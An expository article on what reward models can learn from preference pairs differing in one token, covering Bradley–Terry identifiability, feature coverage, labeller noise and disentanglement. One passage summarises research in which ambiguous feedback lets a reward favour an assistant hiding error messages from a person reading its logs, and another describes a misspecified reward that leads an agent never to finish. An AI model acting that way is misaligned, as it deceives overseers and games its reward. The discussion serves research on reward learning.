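# What a reward model can infer from preference pairs that differ in a single token

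## Reward models, preference pairs and one-token edits

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that scores the response. Chatbot developers train reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but almost anyone can say which of two answers is better. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as a core reason why the approach works. Reward models are therefore trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one somebody preferred. Training adjusts the model so that it scores the preferred response higher in as many pairs as possible.

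Most reward models are language models in which developers have replaced the part that predicts the next word with a small one that outputs a number. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they usually read this number off at the end of the text, so the response gets one score as a whole rather than a score for each word. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on the subject, says the score reflects helpfulness and honesty, but also tone, format, length, and the labellers' psychology and culture.

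The reward model then scores text that no labeller has seen. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3, Meta's family of language models, typically sampled between 10 and 30 responses to a prompt and trained the language model on the one that the reward model scored highest. They also used the scores to clean their data, counting an example as high quality if its score was in the top quarter. Other developers use reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tests a reward model by using it to pick the best of eight responses to each prompt, with two other reward models judging the picks. In any of these uses, a reward model that ranks its training pairs correctly for the wrong reason can do harm, because new text will eventually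 include cases where the wrong reason and the right one lead to different rankings.

Preference pairs are slow to collect. Llama 3's annotators held conversations with the models, compared two responses from two different models at each turn, and marked the winner as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Only pairs marked "significantly better" or "better" were used for training. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, three to five people judged each pair. The developers kept the three judgements that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. Some interfaces also let labellers mark two responses as equally good, which produces a tied pair. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce these grades to chosen or rejected before training. A "chosen" response is only the better of the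 two shown, and both may be wrong.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from scores to labels, developers need a rule that connects the two. The most common one dates from 1952. The Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Here r is the score, and σ, the logistic function, squeezes any difference d into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. Training then minimises a loss, which for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label:

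loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731, and the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. The size of the loss's slope determines how strongly training pushes the two scores apart. It equals one minus the probability, here 0.269. When the difference reaches 3, the probability is 0.953 and the slope's size falls to 0.047. If the label were reversed at the original scores, the loss would be 1.313 and the slope's size 0.731.

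The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2. The formula also doesn't include the reason one response was preferred. Any change to the model that raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's lowers the loss, whether the model does this by checking facts or by counting letters.

Many developers train the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but scores a response y to a prompt x as β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where β is a constant and π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) are the response's probabilities under the model in training and a frozen reference model. The full score has another term, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Much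 of the work on near-identical pairs uses DPO, which raises the same question about what a pair teaches.

### One token, one word, one thing

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units that a language model reads. A common word is often a single token, while a rare name may take three or four. A one-token pair is a preference pair whose responses are identical except for one token.

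The average response in Llama 3's preference data was 284 tokens long, and when two models answer the same prompt independently, their responses will differ in wording, order, length, tone and content. The feature difference, Δφ, lists how much the two responses differ on each measured property, such as length in tokens or number of false statements. For an ordinary pair, nearly every entry is nonzero. One-token pairs are attractive because it seems like changing a single token should leave only one nonzero entry.

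Replacing one word may change several tokens, and it makes the response longer if the new word has more tokens than the old one. Inserting or deleting a token always changes the length. For example, adding "not" to "Canberra is the capital" makes the sentence false and one token longer. Levenshtein distance, a standard measure of how far apart two texts are, counts a substitution, an insertion and a deletion as one step each, so it doesn't distinguish edits that change the length from edits that keep it.

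"Minimal pair" and "counterfactual pair" are looser terms than "one-token pair". A minimal pair is made by editing a response as little as possible to change one thing, and a one-token pair is the limiting case. A counterfactual pair consists of a response and a version edited to show what would follow if one attribute were different. The term doesn't limit the size of the edit, and making a rude answer polite may require rewriting half of it.

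### Where near-identical pairs come from

Ordinary data collection yields few preference pairs that differ in a single token, and developers may discard the ones it does yield. Meta, for example, discarded pairs whose responses were too similar. Most near-identical pairs exist because a person or a program edited one response to make the other.

After choosing the better response, Llama 3's annotators could edit it to improve it, which gave the ranking edited, then chosen, then rejected. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) built a dataset entirely from corrections. They asked annotators to correct models' descriptions of images, changing only the passages that the image contradicted. The responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. The corrections were most often about which objects were in the image or where they were.

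Yu and colleagues also state the assumption that makes such pairs appealing. They divide the difference between two responses into three parts: the behaviour people truly prefer, a shallow bias that accompanies preferred responses (such as heavier use of certain words), and random variation in phrasing. They argue that corrections leave only the first part. The shallow bias is an example of a spurious feature, a property that goes with preference in the training data but that the developers did not intend as a reason for it. A correction surely removes much of this bias. The claim that it removes all of it is much stronger, though it sounds more plausible when the edit is smaller.

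Human edits can be large, though. In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), one group of annotators wrote feedback on responses and another group edited the responses to match. Edits to general answers added 34 characters on average, but edits to code added 782, probably because the editors wrote comments and handled extra cases. The same dataset pairs good edits with bad ones that ignored the feedback. The bad edits shortened the responses by 122 characters on average, while the good ones lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because deleting is less work than writing. Changes in length vary far more between individual edits than between these averages, so length is a weak and unintended clue to which edit is the good one.

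Users of writing and coding assistants produce edited pairs without being asked, whenever they revise a draft before using it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) treats the edited version as preferred to the original. According to the paper, these pairs differ statistically from the usual kind because the user wrote the second response by editing the first. The Bradley–Terry model can still hold, but only if the odds of editing y into y′ rather than y′ into y equal the ratio of the two responses' probabilities under an ideal model. Real users have deadlines and favorite phrases, and it is unknown how closely their edits follow that ratio.

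The easiest way to make a closely matched preference pair is to introduce errors into a good response. In the image-and-text part of the Llama 3 work, a language model inserted subtle errors into good responses to make rejected ones. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) did the same for mathematics, prompting a model to replace, swap or delete something in each step of a correct solution, such as a number or a term in a sum. Each edit affected only around ten tokens, and the paper used a cap on Levenshtein distance to exclude larger changes. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) worked with structured records extracted from text and swapped one category label for another that the model had confused with it. Some of its rejected responses instead lack a record or contain a spurious extra one, so they also differ in length from the preferred responses.

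Mutation testing is a much older version of the trick, in which programmers make small behaviour-changing edits to working code. *RAPO-Sol* (2026) uses damaged programs in Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts, as rejected responses, and targets the damage at places that matter, such as access control. It warns that purely stylistic changes give a weak signal and heavy changes make the comparison trivial. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026), a study of whether language models internally register that code is wrong, applied 20 kinds of mutation to correct programs. Deleting a statement was the most frequent kind on one of its two benchmarks, at about 31%. Deletion tends to make the buggy program shorter, and the study warns that a model may rely on code length or variable names instead of meaning.

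When a program creates a pair by inserting an error into a response, usually nobody compares the two versions. The program labels the original as preferred by default. This avoids annotator fatigue and mistakes, but it also means that any regular pattern in the program's edits, intended or not, correlates with the label.

*DCRM* (2025) proposes grading preference pairs by a ratio that favors small edits. The numerator grows with the difference in reward between the two responses, which is meant to capture the wanted differences, and the denominator grows with their distance in tokens and in probability. A one-token pair with a clear winner should score very high. But the numerator comes from an existing reward model, so using the measure means assuming that this model already scores responses for the right reasons.

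### Canberra or Sydney

For example, a labeller might be given the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and prefer the response "The capital of Australia is Canberra" to "The capital of Australia is Sydney". These responses differ in a single token if the tokenizer stores each city name as one token.

Changing "Sydney" to "Canberra" in an answer about Australia's capital changes only one token, but it changes whether the answer is true, how familiar the name is, and whether the answer agrees with the labeller's belief. A preference for Canberra could reflect any of these. Truth is the obvious explanation, but a reward model that favoured less familiar names would also rank this pair correctly. The labeller may also have picked the answer that matched their belief, and would have picked Sydney if they had believed it was the capital.

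More pairs of the same sort need not help. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) includes instructions for writing wrong answers to capital-city questions, and the suggestions include the country's largest non-capital cities and cities that people commonly mistake for the capital. That is sensible if the aim is to make the questions hard. It also means that for Australia, Turkey or Canada the wrong answer will tend to be the more famous city. A thousand pairs like that repeat the coincidence a thousand times. (The same instructions also suggest capitals of neighbouring countries, which would break the pattern at least some of the time.)

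"The reason for the preference" can mean three things here. The intended reason is the property that the people collecting the data want the reward to depend on, presumably truth. The operative reason is the property that determined the labeller's choice, and the learned reason is the property that the trained reward model responds to. Even if every label is correct, a developer may want truth, the labellers may choose what sounds familiar to them, and the reward model may respond to some third property.

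Asking labellers for their reasons is of limited help. Only 5.9% of the written justifications collected for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) discussed style. The paper takes this as a sign that its instructions to focus on substance worked. That may be so, but labellers who have been told to ignore style also have good reason not to mention it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and few labellers would give that as their reason.

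The reason for a preference is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of a given kind would rule out every other reason. Assuming unlimited data distinguishes having too few pairs from having the kind of pairs that could never determine the reason. The question is when one-token pairs make the reason identifiable, and when several reasons fit every pair equally well.

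## Theory: what one-token comparisons fix mathematically

The most cautious starting point is a reward model that can give any score to any response, with no rule connecting the score to the words. Take a single prompt, and assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly and that labellers judge each pair as often as needed. If they prefer A to B with probability p, turning the logistic function around gives

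r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A pair that labellers split 73.1% to 26.9% therefore fixes only the difference between the two responses' scores, which is 1. Adding the same amount to both scores would leave that difference unchanged, and the pair doesn't constrain the scores of any other responses.

### Chains of one-token edits

Differences add up, though. Suppose responses are three tokens long and the vocabulary has two tokens, a and b. The eight possible responses, from aaa to bbb, correspond to the corners of a cube, and the cube's 12 edges correspond to the one-token pairs. Say labellers prefer baa to aaa 59.9% of the time, bba to baa 47.5%, and bbb to bba 66.8%. The differences are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.7, which sum to 1.0. Labellers should then prefer bbb to aaa 73.1% of the time, even though nobody has compared them and they differ in every position.

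In general, pairs fix all the scores for a prompt, up to one shared constant, if a chain of pairs leads from every response to every other. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys this and related results. Seven well-chosen pairs are enough for eight responses, but nine of the twelve one-token pairs leave the score of bbb undetermined if the three missing pairs are the ones that involve it.

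The remaining five pairs are redundant if the Bradley–Terry model is right, but they are the only way to test it. Under the model, the four score differences around one face of the cube, from aaa to baa to bba to aba and back to aaa, must sum to zero. Seven pairs that connect all eight responses contain no such loop, so some set of scores will fit them whatever the labellers' percentages are. Eight responses form 28 pairs, including those that differ in more than one token, and in principle each pair could have its own unrelated probability. The Bradley–Terry model has only seven free numbers to fit all 28. As Fang and colleagues point out, it cannot represent circular preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors.

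*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the Bradley–Terry model holds whenever the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two sources, one for each. Making one response by editing the other breaks that independence, and the paper warns that the model may then be wrong. If it is, training finds the closest fit the model allows. In the paper's simulation with 131,072 comparisons, predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the model was right and 6.6 when it was wrong, and more data did not close this gap.

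Long chains also need many labels. If 100 labellers judge each pair and split about evenly, the standard error of each score difference is about 0.2. This error grows with the square root of the chain's length, so after 100 edits it is about 2, enough to make an even split look like an 88% preference. If seven connecting pairs have only one label each, no finite best-fitting scores exist. Ford proved in 1957, as Fang and colleagues recount, that such scores exist only if every way of dividing the items into two groups leaves each group with at least one win over the other. Removing any one of the seven pairs splits the responses into two groups with only one win between them, so the fit keeps improving as that pair's score difference grows toward infinity.

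### Why nobody can compare everything

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single prompt has 10^100 possible 20-token responses, and connecting them would take 10^100 − 1 pairs. Labellers compare responses to the same prompt, so no chain of pairs links one prompt to another, and each prompt has its own undetermined constant. Llama 3's developers presumably compared scores across prompts when they kept the examples scoring in the top quarter, but preference pairs alone don't determine how such scores compare.

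A reward model therefore has to fill in nearly all scores using some assumption about how scores relate to text. The simplest is additivity, where each position adds an amount to the score that depends only on the token there. Changing the first token from a to b then changes the score by the same amount whatever the other tokens are, and the two-token example needs only three pairs, one for each position. For 20-token responses and a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of pairs needed falls from 10^100 to about two million, which would be expensive but conceivable to collect.

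Language is not additive, because a token's effect on the score can depend on the other tokens. If true answers score 1 and false ones 0, replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" raises the score of "Sydney is indeed the capital" by 1 but lowers the score of "Sydney is not the capital" by 1. An additive model has a single number for this replacement. If both kinds of pair are equally common, the best-fitting number is zero, so the model learns nothing about which city is the capital. One could let every combination of two positions contribute its own amount, but this adds about 1.9 trillion unknowns and still fails for interactions among three tokens.

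Even a complete list of scores for one prompt would not show why some responses score higher than others. If the true answers all score higher, truth could explain the scores, but so could any other property that coincides with truth among those answers. Fang and colleagues describe a formal version of this problem. When every item has its own free score, that score can absorb the effect of any fixed property of the item, so the property's weight is not identifiable without further constraints. The list would be enough if the reward model only had to score the responses on it, but for new prompts, the reward has to depend on properties that responses to different prompts share.

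### A reward built from features

The usual simplification is a linear reward, r(y) = w·φ(y). Here φ(y) lists the measured properties of the response, w lists their weights, and the dot means multiplying each property by its weight and adding up. In a language model, φ is usually the internal representation just before the final layer. A real reward model also has to learn these features, but for now they are given. Each pair then supplies one equation:

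w·Δφ = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If a vector v satisfies v·Δφ = 0 for every pair in the data, then w and w + v predict the same labels for all the pairs, and relabelling them cannot distinguish the two. The pairs determine only the part of w that lies in the span of their feature differences, which is the set of directions made by scaling and adding those differences. All the weights are identifiable if and only if the feature differences span the whole feature space. With two features, this requires at least two pairs whose feature differences point along different lines.

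Suppose a labeller compares "Canberra" with "Sydney" as answers to the question of what Australia's capital is. Let the features be truth (1 for a true answer, 0 for a false one) and familiarity (1 for Sydney, 0 for Canberra), and let the labeller's actual weights be 2 and 0.5, so the labeller mostly values truth but mildly favours familiar names. Canberra is true but less familiar, so Δφ = (1, −1), the difference in reward is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the labeller prefers Canberra with probability σ(1.5) = 0.818.

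Someone who sees only this percentage can work out that the truth weight minus the familiarity weight is 1.5. Weights of (1.5, 0), which describe a labeller who cares only about truth, fit perfectly. So do weights of (0, −1.5), which describe a labeller who dislikes famous cities and doesn't care about truth.

Now ask for Australia's largest city. Sydney is the true answer as well as the familiar one, so Δφ = (1, 1) for Sydney against Canberra. The difference in reward is 2.5, and the labeller prefers Sydney with probability σ(2.5) = 0.924. The two equations are

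w(truth) − w(familiarity) = 1.5
w(truth) + w(familiarity) = 2.5.

Adding them gives a truth weight of 2, and subtracting them gives a familiarity weight of 0.5. Four sets of weights that fit the capital question equally well make very different predictions about the largest city:

| Weights (truth, familiarity) | Capital: probability of preferring Canberra | Largest city: probability of preferring Sydney |
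|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 0.818 | 0.924 |
| (1.5, 0) | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| (0.75, −0.75) | 0.818 | 0.500 |
| (0, −1.5) | 0.818 | 0.182 |

More capital-city questions with famous wrong answers would not rule out any of the four rows, but one question of a different kind rules out three of them.

### Good coverage and barely sufficient coverage

Even when the pairs span the space, a small error in the preference rates can change the calculated weights a lot. Suppose the largest-city question is replaced with another capital question whose wrong answer is slightly less famous, so that Δφ = (1, −0.9). In principle, this pair and the original one still determine both weights. But if labellers prefer Canberra 83.2% of the time instead of 81.8%, which is well within sampling error for a few hundred labels, the calculated weights change from (2, 0.5) to (1.1, −0.5), and an apparent liking for familiar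 names becomes a dislike. With the largest-city question as the second pair, the same error changes the weights only to (2.05, 0.45).

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse this for linear rewards with known features and Bradley–Terry labels. They average the matrix Δφ Δφᵀ over the pairs in the data. Their bound on the error in w shrinks as data accumulate, but it measures error only along directions that the averaged matrix covers. For linear rewards, Pukdee and colleagues summarise coverage by the smallest eigenvalue of such a matrix, which measures how much the data vary in their least-covered direction. This eigenvalue is 1 for the capital and largest-city pairs together and about 0.0013 for the two capital pairs.

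Poor coverage matters most when someone uses the reward model to choose responses. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which picking the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons there are. Their pessimistic method first lowers the estimated reward of responses whose features the comparisons cover poorly, and its loss shrinks toward zero as comparisons accumulate. They also suggest collecting new pairs whose feature differences the existing data cover worst. After the capital question, this would mean collecting a pair like the largest-city one, since (1, 1) is perpendicular to (1, −1).

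Pukdee and colleagues tested the idea on real preference data. They trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on the same questions from UltraFeedback, one of the four. PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, had the worst coverage of the test questions, and models trained on it reached 74.8% accuracy. SHP had about 18 times as much coverage and led to 78.4% accuracy. UltraFeedback led to the highest accuracy, 82.2%, with less coverage than SHP but larger differences in reward between responses. Coverage evidently helps, but four datasets that differ in many other ways provide little evidence about how much.

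### Which explanation does training choose?

When many sets of weights fit, the training procedure picks one. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss. For one labelled pair, the step is

w ← w + η(1 − σ(w·Δφ))Δφ,

where η is a small constant. Every step is a multiple of Δφ. If the weights start at zero, they always remain a multiple of Δφ, so each changed feature receives weight in proportion to how much it changed. The procedure has no way to hold back and wait for evidence about which feature mattered.

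If training on the capital question matches the labellers' 81.8%, the weights are (0.75, −0.75), as in the third row of the table. Truth gets less than half its proper weight, familiarity gets the wrong sign, and the model gives Sydney and Canberra equal scores when the question is which city is larger.

The units matter too. Suppose we measure familiarity on a finer scale, with Sydney 3 points above Canberra. Then Δφ = (1, −3), and training gives weights of (0.15, −0.45). Of the 1.5 difference in score, truth now accounts for 0.15 and unfamiliarity for 1.35. A feature's weight is proportional to its change, but its share of the score difference is proportional to the square of its change, so a property that a model represents with large numbers can account for much more of the difference than one it represents with small numbers.

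Developers rarely start with all weights at zero. If the weights start elsewhere, training on one pair moves them only along Δφ and leaves their components orthogonal to Δφ unchanged. A model that already gave truth a high weight would keep some of that advantage, though the pair would have contributed nothing to it.

### When labels record only the winner

The equations above need probabilities, which have to be estimated from repeated labels. Many datasets have only one label per pair, and a program that inserts errors into good responses will label the original as preferred every time. Such hard labels give inequalities instead of equations. The capital question implies that the truth weight exceeds the familiarity weight, and the largest-city question implies that the two weights have a positive sum. Together, these mean that the truth weight exceeds the absolute value of the familiarity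 weight. Truth and familiarity weights of (2, 0.5), (1, 0) and (2, −1.9) all qualify, so even feature differences that span the whole space do not determine the sign of the familiarity weight.

Gradient descent from zero on these two hard labels gives familiarity a weight of zero, because its gains from one pair cancel its losses from the other. A developer who wants the model to reward truth might well prefer this to the correct weight of 0.5. The truth weight keeps growing as long as training continues. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that fitting single labels can in theory push score differences to infinity, but argues that the smoothness of neural networks helps keep them finite and meaningful. Its experiments on artificial data partly support this. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training recovered some information about the true sizes of the differences, though less than a method that also used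 labellers' response times.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest working with the whole set of rewards that fit the feedback, called the feasible set. A probability constrains this set with an equation, and a hard label constrains it with an inequality. They point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set and treat it as the true one. Their method instead chooses the decision with the smallest worst-case loss over the set, and uses that loss to measure how uninformative the feedback is.

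For example, suppose we know only the 81.8% from the capital question and that both weights lie between −2 and 2, and we want to estimate how much more the labeller likes Sydney as an answer to the largest-city question. The true value could be anything from −2.5 to 2.5, so the safest estimate is 0, with a worst-case error of 2.5. Gradient descent also arrived at 0, but its result didn't show how large the error could be. Adding the percentage from the largest-city question reduces the worst-case error to zero.

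### Why noisy labellers reveal more

Labellers who sometimes make mistakes provide more information than labellers who never do, because the frequency of mistakes reveals how close two options are. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* for agents that collect a reward at each step. If labellers err according to the logistic rule, unlimited comparisons between sequences of steps determine the differences in their total reward, whereas labellers who never err reveal only the order of the totals.

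Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show what can go wrong when only the order of outcomes is known. In their example, a safe action yields 0, while a gamble yields either a prize or a loss of 10, with equal probability. Labellers who never err rank the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether the prize is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. A correct order would therefore be enough to pick the best of eight finished responses, but not to choose between uncertain outcomes.

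Skalse and colleagues also find that comparing complete sequences doesn't determine how the total reward is divided among the steps. Text fits their framework if each token counts as a step. One reward function might give a point to the word "Canberra", and another might give it to the full stop for completing a true sentence. Both give the same totals, so they predict the same preferences. A one-token pair shows where two responses differ, but not which token should earn the reward.

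These theorems assume unlimited labels for every possible pair and labeling mistakes that follow an exactly logistic pattern. Skalse and colleagues stress that the results depend heavily on that pattern and that real data are unlikely to match it perfectly. The negative results are more robust than the positive ones, because if comparisons cannot separate two rewards under such favorable conditions, a few thousand real labels won't either.

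### Truth and what the labeller believes

We can add a third feature that is 1 if a response agrees with what the labeller believes and 0 otherwise. A reward model gets no information about the individual labeller, but it can learn to predict what most labellers would believe. For a labeller who knows some Australian geography, this belief feature changes whenever the truth feature does, so the feature differences become (1, −1, 1) for the capital and (1, 1, 1) for the largest city. The familiarity weight is still 0.5, but the pairs now fix only the sum of the truth and belief weights, which is 2, and either weight could account for all of it.

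More pairs make no difference as long as the labeller is right about all of them. Gradient descent starting from zero splits the weight evenly, giving (1, 0.5, 1). When labellers disbelieve the true answer, as with a common misconception, the two weights of 1 cancel and the model's choice depends on familiarity.

Separating the weights on truth and belief requires a labeller who is wrong. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital would compare Canberra with Sydney at Δφ = (1, −1, −1). If the weight of 2 were on truth, this person would still choose Canberra 81.8% of the time; if it were on belief, only 7.6% of the time. It is hard to see how someone who can't check the answer could choose Canberra as often as 81.8% of the time. So the extra pair can separate the weights, but it will probably show that the 2 belongs to belief. To teach the model to reward truth, the developer needs labels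 from someone who can look up the answer.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses labellers who want the right thing but can't see everything that happened. The labeller looks at partial evidence, forms a belief about the events behind it, and compares expected rewards under that belief, with logistic noise. Skalse and colleagues had already shown that if the evidence is complete, unlimited comparisons fix the total reward of every sequence up to a constant. Partial evidence may leave a further ambiguity, which consists of all changes to the reward that average to zero under every belief the evidence could produce. This ambiguity remains even if the developer knows exactly how the labeller forms beliefs.

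In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant installs software and a person reads the log. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used a command that hides error messages. The comparisons determine only the average reward of these two cases, weighted by how likely the reader thinks each one is, so a reward that strongly favours hiding errors fits just as well as one that penalises it. This ambiguity vanishes in a second example, about whether to produce a long and detailed log, because the total reward has to be a sum of rewards for individual states and no such sum averages to zero in the required way. Lang and colleagues also tried both examples with simulated labellers. Ordinary training led to the wrong behaviour in all four settings, while training that took the labeller's beliefs into account led to the best behaviour in three. They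 attributed one of those three successes to luck, because their theory had predicted ambiguity there.

### What substitutions hold constant

Any feature that has the same value in both responses has a zero in Δφ, so its weight drops out of the equation. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Both responses have the first feature, so comparing them gives no information about its weight.

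One-token substitutions never change a response's length, so even an unlimited number of them provides no direct evidence about the weight on length. The chain argument reaches the same conclusion without using features. No series of substitutions turns a three-token response into a four-token one, so each length has its own undetermined constant. If the two-token vocabulary also allows responses of length two, there are 12 responses. Seven substitution pairs can connect the eight three-token responses and three can connect the four two-token responses, but linking the two groups takes an insertion or deletion. The reward difference for that edit combines the effect of length with the effect of the token added or removed.

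Leaving this constant undetermined can be harmful. Knox and colleagues consider an agent that loses a point for each step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step turns the loss into a gain, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Comparisons between behaviours of equal length don't change, because the addition cancels. Knox and colleagues report that this problem arose dramatically in their own experiments. In text, a bonus for every token would favour endless answers without affecting any comparison between answers that differ by one substituted token.

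Knox and colleagues propose instead that people compare behaviour by regret, or how far each choice falls short of the best one available. They prove that, if people judge this way, unlimited comparisons of all equally long stretches of behaviour do fix a reward with the right optimal behaviour. This doesn't help with complete responses to a single prompt, because regret and total reward give the same preferences when two sequences start at the same place, run to the end and involve no chance events.

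Training on substitutions may still change how a neural network scores long answers, because the same internal numbers can encode length and many other things. Such a change would be a side effect, since the two answers in a substitution pair have the same length and so provide no evidence about how length should affect the score. Developers can provide that evidence with pairs of unequal length, including pairs labeled as ties.

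### Labellers who disagree or don't pay attention

Everything above takes the Bradley–Terry formula as given, and more flexible descriptions of labellers leave more undetermined. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that give each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, to represent disagreement among people. The probability of preferring A to B is then

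Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the normal distribution. Means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give 76%. Means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10 also give 76%. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number never changes a preference, and neither does adding a constant to every mean. Preference pairs alone therefore cannot fix both the mean and the variance, even if labellers compare every response with every other.

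Fang and colleagues address this by also asking whether an individual response is better than a low threshold and whether it is better than a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response passes the low one 84.1% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. Then the low threshold is one standard deviation below the mean and the high threshold is at the mean, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. They prove that two thresholds always suffice. In their experiments, however, the answers came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the resulting scale was only as trustworthy as those models.

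*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers labellers who don't always weigh up the responses. In its model, the log-odds of a choice equal the reward difference multiplied by the labeller's attention, plus a default, which is a leaning unrelated to reward. The 1.5 from the capital question could reflect a reward difference of 1.5 with full attention, a difference of 3 with half attention, or no attention and a default of 1.5 towards Canberra. The paper proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed percentages exactly. A larger reward model or more labels of the same kind would not reveal which combination is correct.

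## Theory: when a change in text can be traced to one underlying property

The calculations so far used known features, but a reward model receives only tokens. Its underlying language model computes thousands of internal numbers for each response, but none is labelled "truth", and a single number may mix truth with length and tone. The reward model has to learn its features and their weights together from the same pairs.

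An edit can be measured by how many tokens it changes or by how many underlying properties it changes. Replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" changes one token and at least three properties. Rewriting a curt answer politely may change forty tokens but, if the editor is careful, only one property. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022) gives the example of pressing an arrow key while reading on a screen. Most of the pixels change, but only because the page moved. Developers want a one-token pair to be a one-property edit, where the two responses differ in exactly one property that could matter, but changing only one token doesn't guarantee this.

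### Why pairs help at all

Without pairs, even unlimited text can't reveal the underlying properties. Suppose every response has two hidden properties, each drawn independently from the same bell curve centered at zero, and a fixed process turns the two numbers into text. Each response can also be described by the sum and the difference of those numbers, both divided by √2. These are also independent draws from the same bell curve, and a process that first converts them back to the original numbers would produce the same texts equally often. The texts therefore can't show which description was the original.

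Pairs can break the tie. If two responses differ in only one of the original properties, then the sum and the difference both change. Someone who knows that each pair changes a single property can therefore reject the mixed description. (They do have to know this, because the pair alone doesn't show it.)

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved a general version for pairs of images. In their model, each image has d hidden factors, such as an object's colour and position, and a fixed process turns the factors into pixels. The second image in a pair shares d − k of the factors with the first, and the other k are drawn again. A learner that has unlimited pairs and knows k can recover each factor separately without knowing which ones changed, although the order of the factors is arbitrary and each may be on a distorted scale.

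The theorem assumes that the factors are independent, continuous and identically distributed, that the process is smooth and has a smooth inverse, and that k is the same for every pair. It also assumes that, for each factor, there are two pairs whose sets of unchanged factors have only that factor in common. Taken literally, this last condition requires about half the factors to change, which excludes one-property edits whenever there are more than three factors. With ten factors, for example, any two pairs that each change one factor have at least eight unchanged factors in common. Comparing many pairs at once, rather than two, would presumably remove this restriction.

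Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may not satisfy their assumptions. Their practical methods estimate which factors changed in each pair and worked reliably in a study that trained more than 15,000 models on five image datasets.

### Changing one property, or several in different combinations

Ahuja and colleagues cover one-property changes directly and don't require the properties to be independent. Each example has a list of continuous properties z, and different values of z always produce different data. An agent adds each of a fixed set of unknown shifts to z, and the learner sees the data before and after. The learner then looks for an encoder f, and a guess δ′ for each shift, that satisfy

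f(data after) = f(data before) + δ′.

If the shifts span the whole space of properties, and a technical smoothness condition holds, any such encoder recovers the properties up to an affine transformation. A learned feature might still mix properties, such as truth plus half of familiarity. If each shift also changes exactly one property, and the learner is restricted to solutions with shifts of that kind, the mixing disappears and the learned features match the real properties except for their order, their scales and a constant.

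Their results on shifts that change several properties at once are more useful for text, because swapping a token usually changes more than one property. If the shifts change separate blocks of properties, the learner can tell the blocks apart but not the properties within a block. Overlapping blocks let it distinguish more. Suppose responses have four properties: truth, familiarity, formality and length. Some edits change truth and familiarity, some change familiarity and formality, some change formality and length, and some change length and truth. The learner can then recover all four properties, because each is the only one that two of these kinds of edit have in common. For example, the first two kinds share only familiarity.

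This takes eight shifts instead of four, because the shifts within each block must point in two different directions. The learner must also know which shifts belong to the same block. For truth and familiarity, the capital and largest-city questions would supply the two directions, (1, −1) and (1, 1). A token that changes several properties can therefore still be used, as long as other tokens change them in different combinations.

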